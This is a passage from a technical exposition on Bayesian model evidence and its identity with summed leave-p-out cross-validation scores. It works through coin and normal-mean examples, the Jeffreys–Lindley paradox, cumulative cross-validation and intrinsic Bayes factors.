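The log evidence is therefore the total log score of a forecaster who predicts each observation in turn, updating on each one before predicting the next. Philip Dawid built a general approach to statistics on this kind of forecasting. He named the approach "prequential", short for predictive sequential, in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, credits him with the resulting interpretation of evidence, that the model with the highest evidence is the one that best predicted the data in sequence under the log score.

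The coin from the first section landed heads, heads, tails, heads. The model with a uniform prior gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5 in turn. Their product is 1/20, the same value the integral gave.

The tosses could have come in another order. Each prediction would then have been different, but the product would not.

| Order | First toss | Second | Third | Fourth | Product |
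|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T H H H | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/20 |
| H T H H | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/20 |
| H H T H | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/5 | 1/20 |
| H H H T | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 1/20 |
| Average log | −0.693 | −0.752 | −0.765 | −0.785 | sum −2.996 |

Four tosses have 24 possible orders, but swapping the three heads among themselves changes nothing, so each row stands for six orders. The sum in the bottom right corner is $\ln(1/20)$.

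### Averaging over every order

Each column of this table gives a cross-validation score. In the last column, the model has updated on three tosses and predicts the remaining one. Each of the four rows holds out a different toss, so the average log of the column's entries is the leave-one-out score. In the second column, the model has updated on one toss and predicts one of the other three, as in leave-three-out.

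Fong and Holmes proved that this works for every exchangeable Bayesian model, meaning one that gives a dataset the same probability in whatever order the observations come. Models that treat observations as independent once the parameters are fixed all have this property. Write $y_T$ for the observations in a training set $T$. The leave-p-out score per observation is

$$S_p=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{p}}\sum_{|T|=n-p}\;\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(y_j\mid y_T),$$

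and their Proposition 2 is

$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_{p=1}^{n}S_p.$$

The proof generalizes the coin table. The table now has one row for each of the $n!$ orders of the data, and column $i$ contains the log predictive probability of the $i$-th observation in that order, given the $i-1$ before it.

1. By the chain rule and exchangeability, every row adds up to the log evidence. The average row sum is then the log evidence too, and it equals the sum of the column averages.
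2. An entry in column $i$ depends only on which $i-1$ observations came earlier and which one comes next. Each such combination appears in exactly $(i-1)!\,(n-i)!$ rows, because the earlier observations can come in any order and so can the later ones.
3. The column average therefore gives equal weight to every training set of size $i-1$ and every observation outside it. That makes it the leave-p-out score for $p=n-i+1$. As $i$ runs from 1 to $n$, $p$ runs from $n$ down to 1.

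$S_p$ predicts each held-out observation from the training set alone. Leave-three-out on the coin trains on one toss and predicts each of the other three from it. If the training toss is the tail, each held-out head gets probability 1/3 and the average log score is −1.099. If it is a head, the two held-out heads get 2/3 each and the tail gets 1/3, for an average of −0.637. The tail is the training toss in one of the four splits, so $S_3=(-1.099-3\times0.637)/4\approx-0.752$, as in the table.

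The fair-coin model scores −0.693 at every p, and its four scores add up to −2.773, or $\ln(1/16)$. Its lead over the uniform-prior model is 0 at p = 4, 0.059 at p = 3, 0.072 at p = 2 and 0.092 at p = 1. These leads sum to 0.223, the logarithm of the Bayes factor of 1.25. The lead grows as the uniform-prior model gets more training data because, after three heads, that model gives the held-out tail a probability of only 1/5.

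A dataset of $n$ observations has $2^n-1$ possible held-out sets. For 100 tosses that is about $10^{30}$, too many to score individually, but one integral gives the total. For $h$ heads and $t$ tails under a uniform prior, that integral, the evidence, is $h!\,t!/(n+1)!$. The sum averages the scores within each held-out size, then adds these averages with equal weight. With 100 tosses, the single set that holds out everything therefore counts as much as all $10^{29}$ sets of size 50 together.

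### Leave-one-out as a ratio of evidences

Putting observation $i$ last in the order and applying the chain rule once gives

$$p(y_i\mid y_{-i})=\frac{p(y)}{p(y_{-i})},$$

where $y_{-i}$ is the data without observation $i$. Each leave-one-out prediction is thus the evidence of the full dataset divided by the evidence of a slightly smaller one. The coin's evidence is 1/20. Without the tail it is 1/4, and the ratio is 1/5. Without one of the heads it is 1/12, and the ratio is 3/5. These are the predictions in the last column of the table.

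Turning the ratio upside down gives a formula that Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, uses to write leave-one-out in terms of the full posterior:

$$\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid y_{-i})}=\int\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid\theta)}\;p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta.$$

For the coin, the average of $1/\theta$ over the posterior $20\,\theta^3(1-\theta)$ is 5/3, so each held-out head has probability 3/5, the reciprocal. In principle, then, we can compute every leave-one-out prediction from one fit to all the data.

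Bayesian statisticians usually report leave-one-out as a sum, $\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid y_{-i})$, which is the definition in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?* (2026). For the coin the sum is −3.14, compared with a log evidence of −3.00. Both are sums of four log predictive probabilities. Leave-one-out conditions each prediction on the other three tosses, while the evidence conditions its predictions on zero, one, two and three tosses in turn.

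The same ratio holds for every subset of the data. Porta Mana (2019), in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, used this to derive the identity another way. He wrote the evidence as the $n$-th root of its $n$-th power, split each of the $n$ factors by leaving out a different observation, and then did the same to the evidence of each smaller dataset that remained. The log evidence is then the sum over $k=1,\dots,n$ of the leave-one-out score averaged over all subsets of size $k$. Of the six pairs among the four tosses, three are two heads, with a leave-one-out score of $\ln(2/3)$, and three are mixed, with $\ln(1/3)$. Their average is −0.752, which equals $S_3$. The two sums have the same terms because leaving one observation out of a subset of $k$ is the same as training on $k-1$ and predicting one more.

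Porta Mana also rearranged the sum so that each observation gets a share of the log evidence. An observation's share is its log predictive probability given a subset of the others, averaged over all such subsets with equal weight for each subset size. The tail's share is −1.20 and each head's is −0.60.

He takes this result as a reason to prefer the evidence to any single cross-validation score, because the evidence covers every size of held-out set. Fong and Holmes likewise call cross-validation at one fixed p a "snapshot". The weight this argument deserves depends on the analyst's goal. Someone with 1,000 observations who wants to predict the next one may not care how well the model predicted from only three, and Fong and Holmes recommend dropping the earliest terms.

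### Does swapping training and test data matter?

In leave-one-out, toss 1 helps predict toss 2 and toss 2 helps predict toss 1. Heckerman reports Dawid's warning that this interchange can lead to choosing a model that overfits, and adds that the evidence avoids the problem because it never uses two observations to predict each other. A tutorial abstract on *Prequential Analysis* makes the same point about sequential forecasting, in which two observations cannot contribute to each other's forecasts.

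In the extreme case where every record has been entered twice, an algorithm that copies the nearest record predicts perfectly under leave-one-out cross-validation, because each held-out record still has its duplicate in the training data. A forecaster going through the records in sequence has to predict the first of each pair without having seen its duplicate.

The Fong–Holmes identity shows, however, that letting observations predict each other is not harmful in itself. For every p below $n$, its terms include toss 1 predicting toss 2 and toss 2 predicting toss 1, yet the sum over all p is exactly the evidence. The trouble with leave-one-out is that it keeps only the last column of the table, where each observation is predicted from all the others, so the score omits how well the model predicted from fewer observations.

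### Evidence as accumulated prediction error

Let $L_m$ be the log evidence averaged over all subsets of $m$ observations, with $L_0=0$. Averaging the ratio identity over subsets gives

$$S_p=L_{n-p+1}-L_{n-p}.$$

For the coin, $L_1$ to $L_4$ are −0.693, −1.445, −2.210 and −2.996. Starting from $L_0 = 0$, the differences between successive values are the four scores in the table. When these differences are added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $L_n$, the log evidence of the full data. This is essentially Fong and Holmes's second proof, which uses induction on the size of the held-out set.

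Watanabe states the corresponding result for future data. Let $F_n$ be the negative log evidence of $n$ observations, and let $G_n$ be the expected log loss on a new observation after updating on those $n$. If all observations are independent draws from some distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n]=\mathbb{E}[F_{n+1}]-\mathbb{E}[F_n].$$

By the chain rule, the negative log evidence $F_n=-\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ satisfies $F_{n+1}-F_n=-\log p(y_{n+1}\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)$. Taking expectations of both sides shows that the expected increase from $F_n$ to $F_{n+1}$ equals the expected log loss in predicting the next observation. The expectation can be taken under any distribution of the data, so this identity holds even when the model is wrong.

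The negative log evidence is the sum of the log losses from predicting each observation given the earlier ones. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) uses this relation to derive a rate for prediction error from the growth rate of the evidence. If the model contains the true distribution, the expected negative log evidence after $n$ observations exceeds that of the truth by roughly $\lambda\ln n$. The expected excess loss on the next observation is the amount this gap grows, which is roughly $\lambda/n$. In an ordinary model with $d$ parameters, $\lambda=d/2$, but $\lambda$ can be smaller in neural networks and other models where many parameter values give the same distribution.

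The coin example shows how much the two quantities can differ. If the coin is fair and is tossed 100 times, the uniform-prior model's log evidence is on average about 1.6 lower than the fair-coin model's, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 5. But its expected log loss on toss 101 is only about 0.005 higher. By then it predicts almost as well as the fair-coin model, though the evidence still includes its larger losses on earlier tosses, when it had less data to learn from. Watanabe notes that the combination of model and prior that minimises $F_n$ is not the one that minimises $G_n$.

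### Coherence and the log score

Everything so far has used the log score. Fong and Holmes argue that a Bayesian who wants consistent scores has no alternative. Their Proposition 1 starts from a loss $l(\theta,y)$ for each observation under each parameter value, and the loss of several observations is the sum of their separate losses. A new observation gets the score

$$s(y\mid\text{data})=\log\int g\big(l(\theta,y)\big)\,p(\theta\mid\text{data})\,d\theta,$$

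where $g$ can be any continuous, decreasing function with positive values. They call $g$ coherent if scoring the observations one at a time always gives the same total as scoring the whole dataset at once from the prior:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})=\log\int g\Big(\sum_{i}l(\theta,y_i)\Big)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Without this property, two analysts with the same model and data could report different scores because one received the data in batches or in a different order.

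Two parameter values and two observations are enough to pin $g$ down. Suppose first that the prior puts all its weight on one value, so there is nothing to learn. Coherence then requires $g(a)\,g(b)=g(a+b)$ for any two losses, and among continuous decreasing functions only exponentials $g(l)=e^{-\lambda l}$ satisfy this. Now spread the prior over both values. Suppose that updating on an observation multiplies the weight of each value by $e^{-wl}$, where $w$ sets how strongly the update reacts to losses. Let $l_0$ and $l_1$ be the losses of the two values on the first observation. Writing out the coherence condition and cancelling leaves

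$$\lambda l_1+w\,l_0=\lambda l_0+w\,l_1,$$

and if the two losses differ, this forces $\lambda=w$. The score must penalise losses at exactly the rate at which the update responds to them. Fong and Holmes then check that this choice works for any number of observations and any prior.

In ordinary Bayesian updating the loss is $-\log p(y\mid\theta)$ and $w=1$, so $g(l)$ is $p(y\mid\theta)$. Each observation's score is its log posterior predictive, and these scores sum to the log evidence. By their Corollary 1, the evidence is the only coherent score of this kind for Bayesian inference.

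With a different score, the total can depend on the order of the outcomes. For example, we can score each coin prediction by the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so that lower is better. The uniform-prior model then totals 1.104 if the tail comes first or second, 1.084 if it comes third and 1.064 if it comes last.

However, the theorem is narrower than the phrase "only coherent scoring rule" suggests. It compares choices of $g$ inside a formula that already has a logarithm on the outside, and the squared gap does not fit that formula. The requirement that a score not depend on order can also be questioned. Dawid and Musio (2014) regard this dependence as a freedom to exploit in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*. They study the Hyvärinen score, which uses only the slope and curvature of the log density and so does not change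 when the density is multiplied by a constant. It can therefore be used with priors that do not integrate to one, for which the evidence has no definite value.

The Hyvärinen score, where lower is better, can depend on whether readings are scored jointly or one at a time, and in what order. For example, suppose the readings 1 and 0 come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean that has a standard normal prior. The Hyvärinen score is −2.11 for the pair scored jointly, −1.97 with the 1 first and −1.89 with the 0 first, while the log score is −2.72 in all three cases. Dawid and Musio suggest picking whichever version is easiest to compute or most robust to a wrong model. That is reasonable if the analyst fixes the version beforehand, but choosing it after seeing the data gives her another way to get the answer she prefers.

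### Losses other than the log score

The free loss function in Proposition 1 comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*. Ordinary Bayesian updating requires a probability model for the whole dataset, even when the analyst only wants to know something simple such as a median. Bissiri and colleagues define the parameter directly as the value with the smallest expected loss, which for a median is the absolute error $|\theta-x|$. They then update the prior by

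$$p(\theta\mid x)\propto e^{-l(\theta,x)}\,p(\theta).$$

The updated distribution over $\theta$ minimises the expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. If updating on two observations in turn is required to give the same result as updating on both together, the penalty must be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. When the loss is $l=-\log p(x\mid\theta)$, the update rule is Bayes' theorem.

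The permutation proof needs only that the scores add up to the same total in every order. It therefore carries over to general updating, with

$$Z=\int e^{-w\sum_i l(\theta,y_i)}\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

in place of the evidence. $\log Z$ is a sum of leave-p-out scores over all p, each with the matching score $g(l)=e^{-wl}$.

*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) gives a test for whether $Z$ should be treated as evidence. The total of $e^{-wl(\theta,x)}$ over all possible observations $x$ must be the same for every $\theta$. If it is, dividing by the total gives a proper probability distribution, and the general update is ordinary Bayesian updating. Absolute error passes because its total is always $2/w$, so using it to update beliefs about a median is the same as assuming a Laplace distribution (sharp peak, exponential tails) with a fixed spread. The loss $y^2/(2\sigma^2)$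 for an unknown spread $\sigma$ fails because its total grows in proportion to $\sigma$.

For losses that fail the test, the update does not determine $Z$. Adding a term to the loss that depends on the data but not on $\theta$ leaves every posterior unchanged and multiplies $Z$ by an arbitrary factor. McAlinn and Takanashi's example is empirical likelihood, a method that puts probability weights on the observed data points instead of assuming a distribution. Its loss has two standard forms that differ by $n\log n$. With 100 observations and $w=1$, switching forms changes $Z$ by a factor of $10^{200}$ but does not change the posterior or any prediction.

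If both candidates use the same loss written the same way, the factor cancels from the ratio, and this objection does not apply to the comparison that Fong and Holmes propose. The comparison fails when the candidates use different losses or when two software packages follow different conventions. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing such candidates by their prediction scores on held-out or later data, which these conventions do not affect.

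### Five-fold cross-validation of a random forest

A random forest averages the predictions of several hundred decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. An analyst who scores a random forest by five-fold cross-validation on 100 observations is not approximating the forest's evidence, even though evidence is a sum of cross-validation scores.

A random forest has no model evidence to approximate. The rows of the permutation table, one for each order of the data, have equal sums only if the predictions from every training set come from one joint distribution over the data. Most algorithms do not meet this condition. For example, suppose a coin predictor gives 90% to whichever side has come up more often and 50% in a tie. The probabilities it gives to the observed tosses multiply to 0.0405 for heads, heads, heads, tails and to 0.0225 for tails, heads, heads, heads. The column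 half of the proof still holds, so the sum of its leave-p-out log scores equals its sequential log score averaged over all orders. Fong and Holmes note in their supplement that one can estimate such sums for other kinds of updating by sampling splits at random. But no single integral gives the sum, and it is not the log probability of the dataset under any one model.

The analyst has probably also scored the forest by squared error or misclassification rate. Squared error is close to a log score, since the log score of a normal forecast with a fixed spread is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error. But the spread of a Bayesian forecast usually shrinks as training data accumulate, so even a Bayesian regression model would not satisfy the identity under squared error.

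The evidence of a model for several variables scores its predictions of all of them, but a classifier's user cares only about predicting the class. *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (Kontkanen, Silander and colleagues, 2013) scores only the class predictions, predicting each case's class from its other variables and the earlier cases. The total depends on the order of the data, because the model also learns from the other variables and has not yet been trained on those of later cases. Even so, across 18 public datasets this score selected the best classifiers, while the evidence did a mediocre job.

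The chain rule holds in any order for any joint distribution, but using it with cross-validation scores also requires exchangeable observations. *On Masked Pre-training and the Marginal Likelihood* (2023) applies the identity to the features of a single observation, which are not interchangeable. In masked pre-training, a neural network learns to fill in hidden parts of its input, and the paper argues that the scores of these guesses over all possible masks add up to the model's log evidence. This works if the model predicts each particular feature from the particular features that remain visible. Cross-validation instead trains the algorithm on the remaining observations as if they were a complete dataset. With a daily time series, it would treat Monday and Wednesday as consecutive days when predicting Tuesday. When each patient contributes many records, the identity can still hold with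 whole patients as the units.

Even for an exchangeable Bayesian model under the log score, five-fold cross-validation of 100 observations estimates only $S_{20}$, one of the hundred terms in the evidence, and uses only 5 of the roughly $5\times10^{20}$ possible held-out sets. A candidate can score best on that term and still have lower evidence than another candidate. The case for choosing a random forest by five-fold cross-validation has to come from the oracle inequalities of the previous section, which require no prior and no joint distribution.

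## How the prior and the earliest predictions affect each score

The log evidence of $n$ observations is the sum of the leave-p-out scores $S_1$ to $S_n$, so predictions made from little or no data count as much as those made from most of it. $S_n$ scores predictions made from the prior alone. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses only $S_1$, for which the model trains on all but one observation.

Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. With 100 observations, these are the ten scores from $S_{100}$ to $S_{91}$, whose predictions use zero to nine training observations. Candidates often differ most on these scores because their priors still determine what they predict. A few early terms can therefore determine a Bayes factor, even though all hundred have the same weight.

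### A hundred readings and two priors

Suppose 100 independent readings from a normal distribution with variance 1 have a sample mean of 0.3 and a sample variance of 1. One model fixes the true mean $\theta$ at 0. The other gives $\theta$ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. The sample mean has a standard error of 0.1, so it lies $z=3$ standard errors from zero, and a conventional significance test gives a p-value of 0.0027.

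The Bayes factor in favour of the free mean is

$$B=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n\tau^2}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n\tau^2}{1+n\tau^2}\right).$$

With $\tau=1$ the Bayes factor is 8.6, which favours the free mean. With $\tau=100$ it is 0.09, which favours zero by about 11 to 1. The estimate of $\theta$ is almost the same under both priors. Its posterior mean is 0.297 with $\tau=1$ and 0.300 with $\tau=100$, and its posterior standard deviation is 0.10 in both cases.

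Leave-one-out hardly notices the change either. For a very wide prior, the free mean's lead in total log score is

$$\frac{z^2}{2}-\frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{n}{n-1}-\frac{s^2}{2}\approx 4.5-0.5-0.5=3.5,$$

where $s^2$ is the sample variance. The lead is 3.50 with $\tau=100$ and 3.51 with $\tau=1$, because 99 readings outweigh any prior this wide. That depends on having many observations per parameter. Ridge regression's penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on the coefficients, and analysts tune it by cross-validation precisely because the predictions do depend on it when there are many coefficients and few data.

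Changing $\tau$ from 1 to 100 lowers the log evidence by 4.56. In the identity, the single term $S_{100}$ accounts for 3.99 of this drop, the next two terms for 0.32, and the other 97 together for 0.25. A prior with $\tau=100$ puts most of its probability on readings tens of units from zero, so it gives a reading near zero a density of about 0.004, against 0.28 for $\tau=1$. After two or three readings, the two versions of the model make almost the same predictions.

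At its best-fitting value, $\theta=0.3$, the free-mean model makes the data $e^{4.5}\approx 90$ times as probable as the zero-mean model does. The Bayes factor for the free-mean model is this ratio times a penalty called the Occam factor, which is roughly the standard error divided by the prior width. This penalty is about 0.1 for $\tau=1$ and 0.001 for $\tau=100$. Doubling a wide $\tau$ therefore halves the Bayes factor however large the sample is. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, remarks that this dependence on the prior can surprise people used to Bayesian estimation, where the influence of the prior usually fades as data accumulate.

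This is the Lindley–Bartlett paradox, or Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. In 1957 Dennis Lindley showed that for any fixed $z$, however large, there is a sample size at which the Bayes factor favours the null hypothesis as strongly as one likes. The formula above depends on $n$ and $\tau$ only through $n\tau^2$, so a million readings with $\tau=1$, $z=3$ and a sample mean of only 0.003 give the same 11 to 1 in favour of zero. Maurice Bartlett soon pointed out that Lindley had left out the width of the prior, and that including it makes the result much more arbitrary. Harold Jeffreys had described the dependence on sample size in 1939 but thought it would rarely matter in practice.

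Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, distinguishes the lesson that Bayesian and frequentist tests diverge as the sample grows from the lesson that very vague priors cause trouble in testing. The second lesson matters more for comparing evidence with cross-validation. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) notes that, in the limit of infinite prior variance, the Bayesian selects the null model regardless of the data.

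### Scoring after a preparatory phase

Fong and Holmes's remedy is to train each model on some of the data before scoring starts. Their cumulative cross-validation score adds up $S_1$ to $S_P$ and drops the terms with less training data. With 100 observations and $P=90$, every scored prediction comes from a model trained on at least ten observations.

This score has a simple Bayesian meaning. The conditional evidence is the probability that a model gives to held-out data after updating on a training set $T$. Like a leave-one-out prediction, it is a ratio of evidences, $p(y)/p(y_T)$. The posterior from the training set serves as the prior for the rest. As the previous section showed, each $S_p$ is the difference between the average log evidence of subsets of $n-p+1$ observations and that of subsets of $n-p$. When we add these differences for $p=1,\dots,P$, everything cancels except the two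 ends:

$$\sum_{p=1}^{P}S_p=\log p(y)-\frac{1}{\binom{n}{P}}\sum_{|T|=n-P}\log p(y_T)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{P}}\sum_{|T|=n-P}\log\frac{p(y)}{p(y_T)}.$$

The cumulative score is therefore the log conditional evidence, averaged over every way of setting aside $n-P$ observations for training. The table below gives the comparison for the hundred readings, and its middle columns show the difference in cumulative scores as odds.

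| Prior width $\tau$ | Bayes factor for the free mean | After setting 10 readings aside | After setting 50 aside | Leave-one-out lead (log units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18.2 | 16.3 | 5.5 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 12.5 | 5.3 | 3.51 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11.6 | 5.2 | 3.50 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 11.6 | 5.2 | 3.50 |

Setting aside ten readings removes nearly all the effect of widening the prior from 1 to 100. The odds are lower when 50 are set aside, mainly because only 50 readings remain to be scored.

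Fong and Holmes tested the remedy on a simulated regression with 100 observations. The true relationship was a straight line with slope 0.5, and the noise had variance 1. They compared constant, linear and quadratic models, giving all three the same vague prior on the intercept and varying the prior variance of the other coefficients.

| Prior variance | Score | Constant | Straight line | Quadratic |
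|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Log evidence | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
| 0.1 | Cumulative, 10 set aside | −153.80 | −150.39 | −150.94 |
| 1 | Log evidence | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| 1 | Cumulative, 10 set aside | −153.80 | −150.77 | −151.90 |
| 10,000 | Log evidence | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |
| 10,000 | Cumulative, 10 set aside | −153.80 | −150.91 | −152.30 |

(Fong and Holmes multiply the cumulative scores by $n/P$ to put them on the scale of the evidence.)

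With the two narrower priors, the evidence favors the straight line. With a prior variance of 10,000, it favors the constant by about 7 to 1. According to the Occam factor, raising a coefficient's prior standard deviation from 1 to 100 should lower the log evidence by about $\ln 100\approx 4.6$. The log evidence falls by 4.55 for the line, which has one such coefficient, and by 9.13 for the quadratic, which has two. The cumulative score favors the straight line under all three priors, and also when 50 or 90 observations are set aside. The table covers one simulated dataset, so it shows how each score responds to the prior but not how often each would find the true degree.

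The regression also shows why the early terms favour simple models. With a prior variance of 1 and a very small training set, the constant predicts best because the line's slope is still badly estimated. As the training set grows, the line predicts better than the constant, and eventually the quadratic does too.

In a second example, Fong and Holmes used medical data on 332 people to test whether a measure of family history helps to predict diabetes. Under one prior, the evidence favoured including the measure by 1.07 log units. Multiplying the prior variance by ten made the evidence a tie but barely changed the posterior for the coefficient. The cumulative score favoured including the measure by 1.50 log units under the first prior and 1.36 under the second. Fong and Holmes call the 1.07 lead strong evidence, which seems generous. It is a Bayes factor of 2.9, and values below 3 are anecdotal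 on the conventional scale, as presented in *Stochastic Bayes factors* (Egidi and Ntzoufras, 2026).

### Intrinsic Bayes factors

The idea of training a prior before testing it is older, and it came from a harder version of the same problem. Many standard "uninformative" priors, such as a flat prior over the whole real line, are improper, meaning that they do not integrate to one. The height of a flat prior is arbitrary. It does not affect the posterior, because it cancels, but the evidence is proportional to it. In the normal-mean example, a flat prior of height 1 gives a Bayes factor of 22.6 for the free mean, and one of height 2 gives 45.

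The arbitrary height of an improper prior is harmless when the candidates belong to one family and share that prior, for example when the analyst is only tuning a constant. The height then cancels from the ratio of their evidences (Martino and Llorente, 2026, *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence*). It does not cancel when one candidate has a parameter that the other lacks.

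James Berger and Luis Pericchi proposed the intrinsic Bayes factor in 1996 for such cases. Berger and Pericchi (2001), in *Objective Bayesian Methods for Model Selection*, describe the method:

1. Take a minimal training sample, the smallest subset of the data that turns the improper prior into a proper posterior for every model. In the normal-mean example, one reading is enough.
2. Compute the Bayes factor on the remaining data, with those posteriors as the priors. The arbitrary height appears in both $p(y)$ and $p(y_T)$, so it cancels.
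3. Average the result over all possible minimal training samples, since the choice of one is arbitrary too.

If the average in step 3 is geometric, its logarithm is the difference between two models' cumulative cross-validation scores with $n-P$ set to the minimal size. Fong and Holmes derived the same formula differently. They allow proper, subjective priors and set aside more data than the minimum. Unlike the original method, their version also applies to models with far more parameters than observations.

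Of the possible averages over training samples, Berger and Pericchi came to recommend the median as the most robust single choice. With several linear models, an intrinsic Bayes factor of A over C need not equal the product of the factors for A over B and B over C. The geometric average avoids this if every model uses the same training samples, because averages of logarithms add up. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) searches over training samples for a lower bound on the Bayes factor, whereas earlier versions of the method averaged over them.

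Training on a minimal sample still uses a prior, chosen implicitly. For the hundred readings, the geometric intrinsic Bayes factor is 5.2. Wang and Pericchi (2020), in *A Bridge between Cross-validation Bayes Factors and Geometric Intrinsic Bayes Factors*, calculate that it should be multiplied by $\sqrt e$, which gives 8.6. This is because in large samples the uncorrected version behaves like an ordinary Bayes factor whose prior is a standard normal curve scaled down to an area of 0.61. The correction restores the area to 1, and the result is close to the Bayes factor with $\tau=1$.

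Two other default methods give similar answers. O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor, which trains the prior on a fraction of the whole likelihood instead of a subset of the data, also gives 8.6 if the fraction is one hundredth. The prior Jeffreys recommended, a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) whose scale is the standard deviation of one reading, gives about 6.5. All of these methods amount to assuming that the mean, if it is not zero, is probably within a few standard deviations of a reading. Berger and Pericchi think a default method should correspond to an actual Bayes factor with a reasonable prior, and that examining that prior is the best way to judge the method.

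### Should a vague prior count against a model?

Defenders of the model evidence say that the prior is part of the hypothesis. "The mean is somewhere within a few units of zero" and "the mean is probably tens of units from zero" are different claims, and a reading near zero supports the first much more strongly. A method that ignores this difference ignores what the models predicted. MacKay and Jeffreys also held this view and considered the Occam factor a virtue, because a model that spreads its probability over a hundred times as many possibilities should get less credit when one of them occurs. Berger and Pericchi list this automatic Ockham's razor among the main reasons to use Bayesian model selection. Cousins adds that the null hypothesis in particle physics is often a serious theory, which physicists believe may hold far more precisely than they can measure. It then makes sense to weigh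 it against a stated range of alternatives.

The opposing argument is that the priors people use in practice are not meant as hypotheses. Andrew Gelman and his collaborators often start from weakly informative priors, which set the rough magnitude of a parameter and let the data determine its value more precisely. Such priors work well for estimation. With plenty of data, making them ten times wider has no noticeable effect on the estimates, but it does change the Bayes factor. Fong and Holmes likewise suggest that it may be inappropriate to penalise a model for the analyst's ability to specify a prior. Even Berger and Pericchi concede that specifying careful subjective priors for every parameter of every model is "essentially impossible" when there are many models, though they warn against ever using arbitrary vague proper priors for model selection.

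Much of this disagreement goes away once we ask whether the analyst believes the prior's predictions. The prior with $\tau=100$ gives a 50% chance that the mean is more than 67 units from zero, when single readings vary by about one unit. The evidence is low because this prior predicted the data badly. But that counts against the combination of a free mean and this prior, so an analyst who picked $\tau=100$ only to be cautious has no reason to conclude that the mean is zero.

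When the analyst has real prior information, the early terms test it, and dropping them discards part of the test. When she doesn't, she can compute the Bayes factor over a range of priors. In this example it peaks at 18.2, at $\tau\approx 0.28$, so no normal prior centred on zero gives a larger Bayes factor in favour of the free mean. This limit is useful because a p-value of 0.0027 might suggest much stronger evidence.

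### What preparatory training costs

The first drawback of averaging the conditional evidence over all training sets is the loss of full coherence. With one fixed training set, the conditional evidence is an ordinary evidence whose prior comes from the training data. The average is not the log probability of the data under any single model, so it does not convert prior odds into posterior odds. It still does not depend on the order of observations within the training and held-out parts, a property Fong and Holmes call conditional coherence.

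Setting aside a fixed fraction of the data to update the prior can give two analysts different Bayes factors for the same data and models. Suppose a coin lands heads 100 times in a row, and we compare the hypothesis that it always lands heads with a model that puts a uniform prior on the probability of heads. The Bayes factor for "always heads" is 101. If we use 10% of the tosses to update the prior and score only the rest, it falls to 101/11, or 9.2. Now the coin lands heads another 100 times. An analyst who updates the 9.2 on the new tosses multiplies it by 201/101 and gets 18.3. One who starts again and sets aside 10% of all 200 tosses gets 201/21, or 9.6.

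Setting aside a fixed share of the data also limits how much support a true law can receive. In the coin example, however many heads come up, the factor stays below 10 with 10% set aside and below 2 with half set aside, while the ordinary Bayes factor grows without limit. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Misconception* makes this objection to posterior Bayes factors, which score data with the posterior from the same data. With these factors, no matter how many apples we saw growing on apple trees, our confidence in the general law would stay in the range that Jeffreys called "not worth more than a bare mention". For the coin, a posterior Bayes factor never reaches 2.

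This objection applies to cumulative cross-validation only if the training share stays fixed as data accumulate. Fong and Holmes suggest three defaults for the amount to set aside for training, which are 10% of the data, 50% of the data, or ten observations per parameter, capped at 10% of the data. The third avoids the limit. It would set aside at most ten tosses for the uniform-prior coin model, so a million heads would favour "always heads" by about 90,000 to 1.

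Having to choose how much data to set aside is also a drawback, because it replaces one arbitrary choice with another. In the normal-mean example, setting aside 50 readings instead of 10 cuts the odds from about 12 to about 5. Wang and Pericchi derive a rule for the training size in a simpler method that trains by maximum likelihood and uses no prior. Under the null hypothesis, with $m$ of $n$ observations used for training, this method's expected log factor in favour of the free mean is $-\tfrac12(n/m-1)$. For the corrected intrinsic Bayes factor it is $-\tfrac12(\ln n-1)$. The two match when $m=n/\ln n$, which is 22 observations out of 100 or 145 out of 1,000. The rule makes the two methods agree on average under the null, but the simpler method's results vary more from sample to sample.

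No general rule for choosing a training sample covers every case. Small training samples can fail when observations carry very different amounts of information, as when a medical study records exact survival times for some patients but only that others were still alive when it ended. Berger and Pericchi (2004), in *Training samples in objective Bayesian model selection*, develop several ways to handle this but say they could not define an optimal training sample.

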